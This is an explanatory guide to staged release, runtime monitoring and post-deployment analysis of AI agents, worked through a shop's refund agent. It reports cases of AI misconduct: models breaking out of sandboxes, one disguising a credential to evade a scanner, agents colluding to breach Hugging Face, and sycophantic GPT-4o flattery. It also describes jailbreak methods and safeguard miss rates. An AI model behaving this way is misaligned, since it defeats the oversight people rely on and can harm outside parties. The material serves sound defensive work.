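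A developer can vet chosen users and ask them to report faults, but those users are a poor sample of the public. If the shop's first customers were its own employees, few of them would try to cheat, so a month without problems would be weak evidence of what would happen with the public.

### What a 5% share can show

A 5% share is 2,500 conversations a day, so the 30,000 needed to support the shop's claim take 12 days. Suppose the agent's true rate of wrong refunds is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The chance of at least one on the first day is:

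$$1-(1-0.001)^{2500} \approx 0.92$$

The agent would pay about 2.5 wrong refunds a day, costing £75. At full release it would pay 50, costing £1,500. A small release therefore exposes a bad agent quickly and cheaply, but takes much longer to show that an agent is good.

| True rate | Wrong refunds a day at a 5% share | Chance of at least one on the first day | Chance of at least one in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
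| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 95% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 45% |

These figures assume that somebody detects every wrong refund. Customers complain when a shop refuses them money, but few will report money they shouldn't have received. If staff check a random tenth of the conversations, the 92% falls to 22%.

The shop can save time by checking only refunds. If 4% of conversations end in a refund, the agent pays about 100 a day at this share of traffic, and one person can check them all in under three and a half hours. Over 12 days, that takes 40 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reading every conversation. If the checkers catch only 80% of wrong refunds, the shop needs 37,500 conversations with no wrong refund detected, which takes 15 days. Checking refunds misses customers whom the agent wrongly refused, so the shop has to look for them separately,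 through complaints and a sample of the other 96% of conversations.

The shop should also decide beforehand what result would send customers back to the staff. Suppose it stops the agent after two wrong refunds in one day. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 71% chance of being stopped on the first day and a 92% chance by the end of the second. An agent with a rate of 1 in 50,000 has only about a 1.4% chance of being stopped over the whole 12 days.

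This rule limits the damage, but the shop still needs the full number of conversations to support its claim. If the shop allows for two wrong refunds, as in the longer test of 63,000 conversations, the stage takes about 25 days. A trial in October would still include no Christmas returns.

### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

The first users of a new model are often the developer's employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that existing evaluations had not revealed.

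In one internal evaluation, the model looked for a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block external access, and then submitted its result. Earlier models had given up at that point.

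In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that checked only single actions could miss the purpose of the whole sequence.

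OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, because forgetting them had contributed to the failures. It added a monitor that reviewed the whole session and could pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

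The limited release worked as intended. While few people were using the model, the release revealed failures the tests had missed. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts and checked the safeguards against the kinds of failure that had prompted them. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

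In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the company for taking the model offline and for its candour. But he argues that learning from use in this way works only if the developer finds the underlying problem, and that patching each new symptom is dangerous. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions addresses a cause, while the monitor mostly limits the consequences.

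### Tests that need protection of their own

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. Agents taking a hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the test's answers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public had never had access to the models in either case.

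METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

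Many of the agents on the message board had been given impossible tasks by mistake. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another such case, in which a model facing a misconfigured, unsolvable test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

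The shop should therefore check that the agent can reach the correct outcome in each test. It should also use dummy accounts and set up an alert in case the agent contacts anything outside the test. A refund agent is unlikely to attack another company, but it could still do harm. If a test copy replayed old conversations while connected to the live e-mail system, it might tell thousands of real customers that a refund was on its way.

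### Monitoring during research and internal use

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Based on later testing, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers' versions of the models had protection that the test lacked.

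In August OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is evaluated with tools or trained with them through reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores). When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

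These arrangements soon faced a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Mint reports that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. That response seems slow compared with the 30-minute rule, if that rule applied to this alert.

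OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, but the system's builders already knew about the attack.

OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. It also describes monitoring in the public release that parallels the company's internal monitoring. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, covers internal deployment only in some cases.

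Internal use can be riskier than a public release because employees may work with versions that lack the public safeguards. A malicious employee could misuse such a model. Models also write much of the code used to develop their successors, so a fault or sabotage in one could affect the next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares internal deployment to a test flight in which the plane falls on people who weren't passengers.

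### Dividing the stages by release date or by exposure

The release date usually divides testing from operation. It is a useful dividing line because everyone can agree on when a release happened, and a named person can sign off on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* largely uses this division. Models at the "High" threshold need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only those at the "Critical" threshold also need them during development.

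The Hugging Face incident fits this division badly, because the test harmed a company that had no part in it. The alternative is to classify each step by who it could harm and whether anyone could reverse the effects. The two divisions give different results for the refund agent.

| Activity | Has the shop released the agent? | Who is exposed | Can the shop reverse the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
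| Invented conversations with a dummy payment system | No | Nobody | There are none to reverse |
| Shadow running | No | Customers whose records the agent reads | Not if their data leaks |
| Replayed conversations with live e-mail | No | Customers who receive false messages | Only partly |
| A 5% share with a £50 limit | Partly | The shop, and customers it wrongly refuses | Mostly, since it can absorb small losses and pay the customers later |
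| All customers with no limit | Yes | The same groups, with larger sums | Perhaps not |

Replaying conversations with live e-mail could harm more people than the 5% share, even though judging by date would group it with the safe work before release. Reversing an action also may not undo its effects. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries built on it.

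People who judge by exposure can get the exposure wrong. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, so anyone filling in a form on who was exposed to the hacking test would probably have written "nobody". It would be better to record what the system could reach if its isolation failed. A model that can find unknown security flaws might reach almost anything connected to the internet, so nearly every test of it would need expensive protection, whereas a refund agent with a few tools could reach far less.

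Exposure is a better guide than the release date to how much protection an activity needs, but the release date is still useful for assigning responsibility. The shop can combine them by requiring the finance director to sign off whenever exposure widens. The director would then first sign off when the agent gets access to live customer records, before it has answered any customers.

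## Protection and monitoring during operation

Once the refund agent is answering customers, the shop can deal with a bad refund in three ways. It can block the payment before the money moves, alert an employee who may still have time to stop it, or record what happened so somebody can study it later. People often call all three "monitoring", so a shop that asks for monitoring may get only a log when it needed a way to block payments.

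### Blocking, alerting and recording

A blocking check must finish before the action runs, so it delays every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. An alert adds no delay because the check can run alongside the conversation, but someone with the authority to act must be free to read it. OpenAI's training run of 20 September, for example, continued for hours after the alert. A record doesn't stop an action, but people need it to work out later what went wrong.

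| Job | Delay for customers | Cost of a mistaken flag | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Everyone waits for the check | An honest customer goes without a refund | Little, until complaints arrive |
| Alerting | None | A reviewer wastes a few minutes | Grows with the number of alerts |
| Recording | Almost none | None at the time | None until somebody reads the log |

Records also contain names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to protect them, and the law sometimes dictates what it must keep.

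Qi and colleagues place checks all along an agent's workflow, from filters on what it takes in to permission gates on what it does, with logging throughout. For the refund agent, four places matter:

- **Input.** A filter on the customer's message can stop a crude attack cheaply, but at this point nobody knows what the agent will do with the message.
- **Retrieval.** The agent reads order records, the returns policy and delivery notes. Access rules can keep it away from other customers' orders, and a scanner can look for instructions hidden in the text.
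- **Tool call.** The agent asks the payment system to send an amount to an account. This is the best place to block a refund, because the request is specific and no money has moved.
- **Output.** A filter on the reply can stop the agent from revealing an address or promising money it can't pay. It is too late to stop a payment that has already gone through.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a safeguard called auto mode that combines two of these. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but lets the agent continue. Before the agent runs a risky command, a separate classifier model decides whether to block it. Reading files and editing the project's own files skip the classifier so that routine work isn't delayed. Everything else goes through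 a fast yes-or-no filter, and only the commands it flags get a slower check with written reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the files and web pages, which could contain hostile instructions. As a result, it can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The shop's guardrail couldn't work this way, because whether a refund is correct depends on the order. The guardrail would have to fetch the order record from the database itself instead of relying on the agent's account.

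When auto mode blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false positive leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. But if the shop's system wrongly blocks a £24 refund, the customer has no other way to get the money. The shop can instead hold a suspicious payment for an hour while a person checks it. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so most customers wouldn't notice the delay.

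### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) gives the broadest account of what people find hard about monitoring. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. They count over 250 participants, although the attendance they list for each workshop adds up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply these categories to the shop.

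| Category | What it asks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed order lookups |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain false refunds |
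| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups are refused more often |

Security is one of six categories in this table, so even a perfect security product would leave most of the table empty. This weakens the case made by vendors who would put runtime controls first.

Practitioners' broadest complaint was that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. For monitoring functionality, they cited drift and the lack of correct answers to compare outputs with. Operations teams struggled with logs scattered across many machines, and security teams struggled with models that may behave differently when monitored. Monitoring was also expensive, and qualified staff were hard to find. Pop-up surveys asking users for feedback mostly attract replies from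 unhappy people. One participant said there was no clear plan for what to do after someone found an anomaly.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which may mean that researchers are neglecting them. But the workshops recorded opinions and didn't measure how common or serious each problem is. They also took place 18 months ago, and agents do far more now.

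Rao and colleagues define monitoring as "any type of measurement" of a system in at least partial operation. This covers both an alarm that goes off during a conversation and a study of last quarter's complaints, so it includes some analysis done afterwards. The definition is reasonable for a survey of the field but too imprecise for a contract. If a supplier promises monitoring in this sense, the shop should ask how soon anybody will look at the results and whether that person can stop a payment.

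### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the agent pays 5 wrong refunds in 50,000 conversations a day, exactly the limit in the shop's claim. A monitor with 90% recall flags 4.5 of them on average. If its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) is 1%, it also flags about 500 of the other 49,995 conversations.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
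| Wrong refunds flagged | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Total flags a day | About 505 | About 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 8% |
| Review time, at five minutes each | 42 hours | 4.5 hours |

Although the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, more than 99% of its alarms are therefore false. If reviewers cost £15 an hour, the shop spends £630 a day on review to prevent at most £135 in wrong refunds, so it would lose less money by paying the refunds. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, review would cost about £68 a day and be worth doing.

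Improving recall to 100% would catch one more wrong refund every two days, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would save more than 37 hours of work every day. Reducing false positives is therefore the priority here, the reverse of the advice for grading tests, because staff reread a test's false alarms only once, while a monitor in operation produces new ones every day.

Monitoring only the 2,000 conversations a day that end in a refund would make the shop's flags more accurate only if the 1% false positive rate also holds for those conversations. If it does, the monitor would raise about 24 flags a day, of which 18% would be right. But a monitor for wrong refunds probably doesn't flag conversations about opening hours, so all 500 of its false alarms may already be on refunds. Its false positive rate among refunds would then be 25%, and excluding the other conversations would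 change nothing.

A false positive rate is therefore meaningful only if the buyer knows which harmless cases were used to measure it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. Depending on the safeguard, between 8% and 39% of them went unanswered. The model refused 8% even without a safeguard, so the lowest rate can't be attributed to a filter.

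*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test in which a new Anthropic safeguard ran in the background on real traffic and would have refused 0.05% of queries. Nobody sorted those queries into harmful and harmless, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of all queries it would have wrongly refused, not a false positive rate. A lightweight check ran on all traffic and passed 5.5% of it to a second check that needed more computing power. Together, the two checks used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

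The calculation for the shop also assumes that reviewers recognise the real cases among the false ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands one at a time. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a normal one, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People looking after their own shop's money may be more attentive than paid testers, but a reviewer who has just cleared 100 false alarms is in much the same position as a tester late in a session.

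### Error rates for one deployed safeguard

Auto mode has unusually detailed published error rates. Anthropic released its own figures when it launched the feature in March 2026, and newer ones in August as it prepared to make it the default for most subscribers. In between, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it independently. Their figures here come from a summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

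| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
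| Apollo Research, invented attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |

The same product misses between 5.7% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. Ji and colleagues gave the agent deliberately vague jobs, such as cleaning up old files, where the danger is that the agent does more than the user meant. About 37% of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions among the 160 that did reach it.

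Anthropic had found the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined at launch, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ji's test concentrates on the cases auto mode handles worst, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary use. The 17% is closer to ordinary use, but with only 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic either, because the attacks were designed to find failures.

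In the launch figures, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overstepping. Adding the slower check cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%.

Auto mode looks better when compared with people. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers mostly approved, and only six of the 1,053 testers rejected a command that auto mode let through. This is good evidence that auto mode is better than an inattentive person clicking "approve", which Anthropic says users do 97% of the time. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

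None of these numbers can be assumed to hold for the refund agent, but they help in deciding what to ask a supplier: how many dangerous cases the test contained, where they came from, and whether the harmless cases were hard.

### Testing the control apart from the model

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which outsiders made 720 attempts on each of three models to hijack Claude Code through content it read. None succeeded with auto mode on. But even without it, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about how much protection auto mode added.

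The confusion matters because the shop may later change its model. If the current model refuses every improper refund in testing, the guardrail may never have had anything to block. A new model that is easier to persuade would then test the guardrail for the first time in operation, with customers' money at stake.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to separate the two. A guardrail that blocks a request sends a fixed message in place of the model's reply, so anyone who runs the system can count those messages and treat the remaining refusals as the model's. They sent 100 harmful requests through the same guardrail in three ways:

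- As words inside a picture, in which case the guardrail produced none of the refusals.
- As disguised text, exactly as an attacker would send it. The guardrail produced 41% to 45% of the refusals.
- As disguised text, with the guardrail also given the plain request behind it. Its share rose to 99%.

A real guardrail never receives the plain request, so the 99% is an artefact of the test, but Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in published testing software. Requests placed in images are a more practical worry. One text-only guardrail blocked all 100 requests when they were typed and none when the same words were in an image. It never received the images, so it blocked no harmless ones either. Whether that causes harm depends on the model behind the guardrail. With a model that answered 60% of such requests when unguarded, a guardrail that could read images reduced the figure to 2%,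 while two text-only ones left it at about 60%. Customers routinely send photographs of receipts, so the shop should put some of its test attacks in photographs.

SC Media recommends testing what happens when the model complies with a forbidden request. The shop can do this at almost no cost by replacing the model with a short script that always complies. If the script requests a £60 refund without a person's approval, the payment system should reject it. If the script requests another customer's order, the database should reject the request without returning any text.

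Controls that judge context are harder to test this way. *Ajar* (2026) put each forbidden action in Claude Code's standing instructions, so that the agent would propose it and auto mode would have to judge it. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, probably because its classifier treated the instruction as permission. Sometimes the agent didn't propose the action, and the score had to exclude those cases because counting them as successful blocks would have credited auto mode for the model's caution.

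### Retesting as attackers adapt

A filter's measured recall reflects the attacks that testers knew about at the time. The earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from extracting dangerous weapons knowledge, checked requests and replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words that looked innocent on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore redesigned the filter to check each reply together with the request, and hired red-teamers to attack it again.

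Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version, about a quarter of the rate. The improvement is likely but not certain. Even if the final version were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness in that many attempts. The attempts also weren't truly independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

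Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, shows a better way to organise a retest. Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks on auto mode and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried the withheld attacks. Auto mode stopped about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so it is worth rerunning old attacks as well as new ones. The shop could ask its own red team to withhold a third of its attacks for the retest.

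### Detecting drift

Attackers aren't the only source of change, and drift can be so gradual that no single day looks unusual. A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting shifts by adding them up. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives its usual form:

$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1} + X_i - \mu_0 - K)$$

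Here $X_i$ is today's measurement, $\mu_0$ is the normal level, *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation, and $U_i$ is the running total. The shop could apply it to the share of conversations that end in a refund:

1. Find the normal level from a stable period. Suppose it is 4.0%, with a standard deviation (the typical daily variation) of 0.2 percentage points.
2. Set the allowance at half the shift worth detecting. To detect a shift of 0.2 points, *K* is 0.1.
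3. Set the alarm level, commonly at five standard deviations, which here is 1.0.
4. Each day, add the amount by which the share exceeds 4.1%, or subtract the shortfall. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. When the total passes 1.0, investigate.

| Day | Refund share | Difference from 4.1% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4.3% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
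| 4 | 4.2% | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.4% | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4.3% | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 4.4% | +0.3 | 1.1 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single day's figure reaches 4.6%, three standard deviations above normal, would have raised none all week. With these settings, a chart that detects both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations, or every 15 months for daily figures, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. That rate assumes each day is independent of the last, which isn't true of a shop in the week after Christmas, so the normal level needs adjusting for the season.

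### When nobody knows the correct answers

The alarm on day 7 doesn't show that the agent is making mistakes, because a faulty batch of shoes would produce the same chart and all the extra refunds would be correct. Missing a rise in wrong refunds is worse than a false alarm. If wrong refunds rose from 5 a day to 50, the shop could lose an extra £1,350 a day, but the refund share would go up by only 0.09 points, which is less than the allowance.

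Charting the error rate itself would be better. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) does this for the share of cancers that a system finds, but that requires knowing which patients had cancer. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that when correct answers arrive late, people use indirect signals and assume that a change in a system's inputs or predictions hints at worse performance. The refund share is such a signal, but it can change when performance hasn't worsened and stay the same when it has.

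The shop gets some correct answers when its staff review flagged conversations. If wrong refunds are as frequent as the shop's claim allows, staff should confirm about four or five a day, and they would notice a jump to 45 by the evening. But if the agent starts making a new kind of mistake that the monitor doesn't recognise, the confirmed count stays flat or even falls. Only checks on a sample of unflagged conversations can reveal those mistakes.

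A monitor can deteriorate unnoticed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message. As a partial remedy, Leong compares the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from when it was known to work. Across 800 trial runs, this detected 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced. These were mostly switches from harmless prompts to harmful ones, which are easier to detect than a slow loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong reset the alarm level using representative traffic.

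Leong also found that a monitor can fail to return any score. Some monitors are language models that reason before giving a score, and if the operator limits their output to save money, they may reach the limit before giving one. With a limit of 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words), three older reasoning models gave no valid score in 100 attempts each. Software that reads a blank answer as a default score would keep reporting that all was well. The shop should treat a blank as a fault, and could also send the monitor a known wrong refund every hour to check that it still raises an alarm.

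### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a stronger response to software they can't fully verify. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, trusted system takes over when an unproven one goes wrong. In the common "simplex" design, which *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* describes for drones, an unproven controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks a safety property. If the controller violates that property, the monitor hands control to a trusted backup. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex software at design time.

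Despite its name, this is mainly a form of protection. Like the £50 limit on refunds, it also makes the evidence easier to get. Developers can show that the monitor will detect a problem in time and that the backup can handle it, without showing that the complex controller is always right. NASA says the whole arrangement must itself be trusted, meaning that it suits its purpose and doesn't introduce new hazards, such as a needless handover at a bad moment.

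The shop can copy part of this. Ordinary code could add up the agent's refunds and, if the total passes a cap in any hour, cut off the agent's access to the payment tool and send all requests to staff. The cap has to be on something measurable, like an amount of money, just as an aircraft's monitor can check height above the ground. No simple code can check whether a refund follows the policy, so small mistakes spread out over time would stay under the cap.

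The shop also needs a backup that can do the job. At two minutes each, 2,000 refunds a day take about 67 hours of work, enough to occupy eight or nine people. If the shop let its refund staff go when it installed the agent, it has nobody to take over.

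## Analysing failures and feeding the findings back

A monitor has to assess a refund within seconds, using the information the shop has at that moment. Two weeks later, the warehouse has recorded whether the shoes came back, and the customer may have complained or asked for the same refund again. Post-production analysis uses this later information to work out what went wrong, how often and why.

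### What analysts work from

The agent's logs are the fullest source. They record every order lookup, proposed refund and guardrail decision, but they don't mark which refunds were wrong. Complaints point directly to failures, but customers seldom complain about being refunded too much. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that, at Pinterest, the share of views going to rule-breaking content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Incident reports, some of which the law may require, explain a few serious cases in detail. To learn how common a failure is, the shop needs a sample in which each conversation had a known chance of being selected.

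The customer's next message can also help reveal a failure. "That isn't my order", for example, strongly suggests that the agent looked up the wrong one. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown failures from how users respond. This method works better for honest customers, because a fraudster who has just received £40 won't object.

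Some failures appear only when analysts compare months of records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. A single mention of a goblin is not an error, so a monitor that checks replies one at a time would not have detected the rise.

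Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts found a cause. Replies in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, making them about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The reward used to train that personality had favoured replies with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, and the habit had then spread to replies without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. A refund agent could similarly become slightly more generous each month to customers who mention their children, while each refund looks defensible on its own.

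### Finding what the monitor missed

The shop's monitor catches 90% of wrong refunds, so if the agent pays 5 a day, the monitor misses one every two days. About 49,500 conversations a day go unflagged. If staff read a random 1,000 of them, the number of missed refunds they can expect to find each day is:

$$0.5 \times \frac{1{,}000}{49{,}500} \approx 0.01$$

That is one mistake every 100 days. If reviewing each conversation takes two minutes and costs £15 an hour, the shop would spend about £50,000 to find one £30 mistake.

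Most of that reading is wasted on conversations in which nobody received any money. If nearly all the monitor's flags fall on refunds, about 1,500 of the day's 2,000 refunds remain unflagged. A reviewer who checks a random 100 of those each day will spend 3 hours 20 minutes a day and find a refund the monitor should have flagged every 30 days.

The shop can find more of the missed mistakes with the same 100 checks by choosing risky refunds more often. Suppose a simple score, based on signs such as new accounts and amounts just under £50, flags 300 of the 1,500 refunds as risky, and these 300 contain 80% of the missed mistakes.

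| | Risky refunds | Other refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged each day | 300 | 1,200 |
| Missed mistakes each day | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Checked each day | 80 | 20 |
| Each mistake found counts as | 3.75 | 60 |

Staff now find a missed mistake about every nine days. But they focus their checks on refunds where mistakes are more common, so the share of mistakes in their sample is higher than the share among all refunds. The last row corrects for this by counting each mistake found as 1 divided by that refund's chance of being checked. If staff find 10 mistakes among the risky refunds over 90 days and none among the others, the corrected estimate is 37.5 missed mistakes, not far from the 45 that the example assumes. Without the correction, the estimate from 10 mistakes in 9,000 checks would be 150.

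A single mistake found among the other refunds would raise the estimate by 60 to 97.5, and there is about a 14% chance of finding at least one in 90 days. Dropping the 20 checks of ordinary refunds would avoid these jumps, but the shop would then never find a new kind of failure that its risk score misses, and the estimate would exclude those failures.

Pinterest has run a larger version of this system every day for over a year. It gives every item some chance of selection, and for the same number of checks, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, the estimates stayed accurate when the risk score became much less accurate, but their range of uncertainty grew by 63%. The steepest weighting they tried made the range 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies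 a similar method to testing models, mixing cases from failure-prone areas with ordinary ones so that no single failure counts for too much.

A second model could read every unflagged refund once the warehouse records are in. Its false alarms then matter a great deal, because only 1 in 3,000 of these refunds is wrong. With 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1.9 refunds a day, of which 0.4 would be real mistakes. Statisticians have a correction for this, where *m* is the share flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

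$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in *f* when failures are rare. If the shop believes *f* is 0.12% when it is really 0.1%, its estimate will be a quarter of the true figure. It's easier to have staff check the two flags a day, which takes about four minutes and finds a missed refund every two or three days. The weighted sample is still worth keeping, since the second model may miss the same mistakes as the monitor.

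### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared too much towards pleasing people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

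OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems, yet none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the update.

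Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

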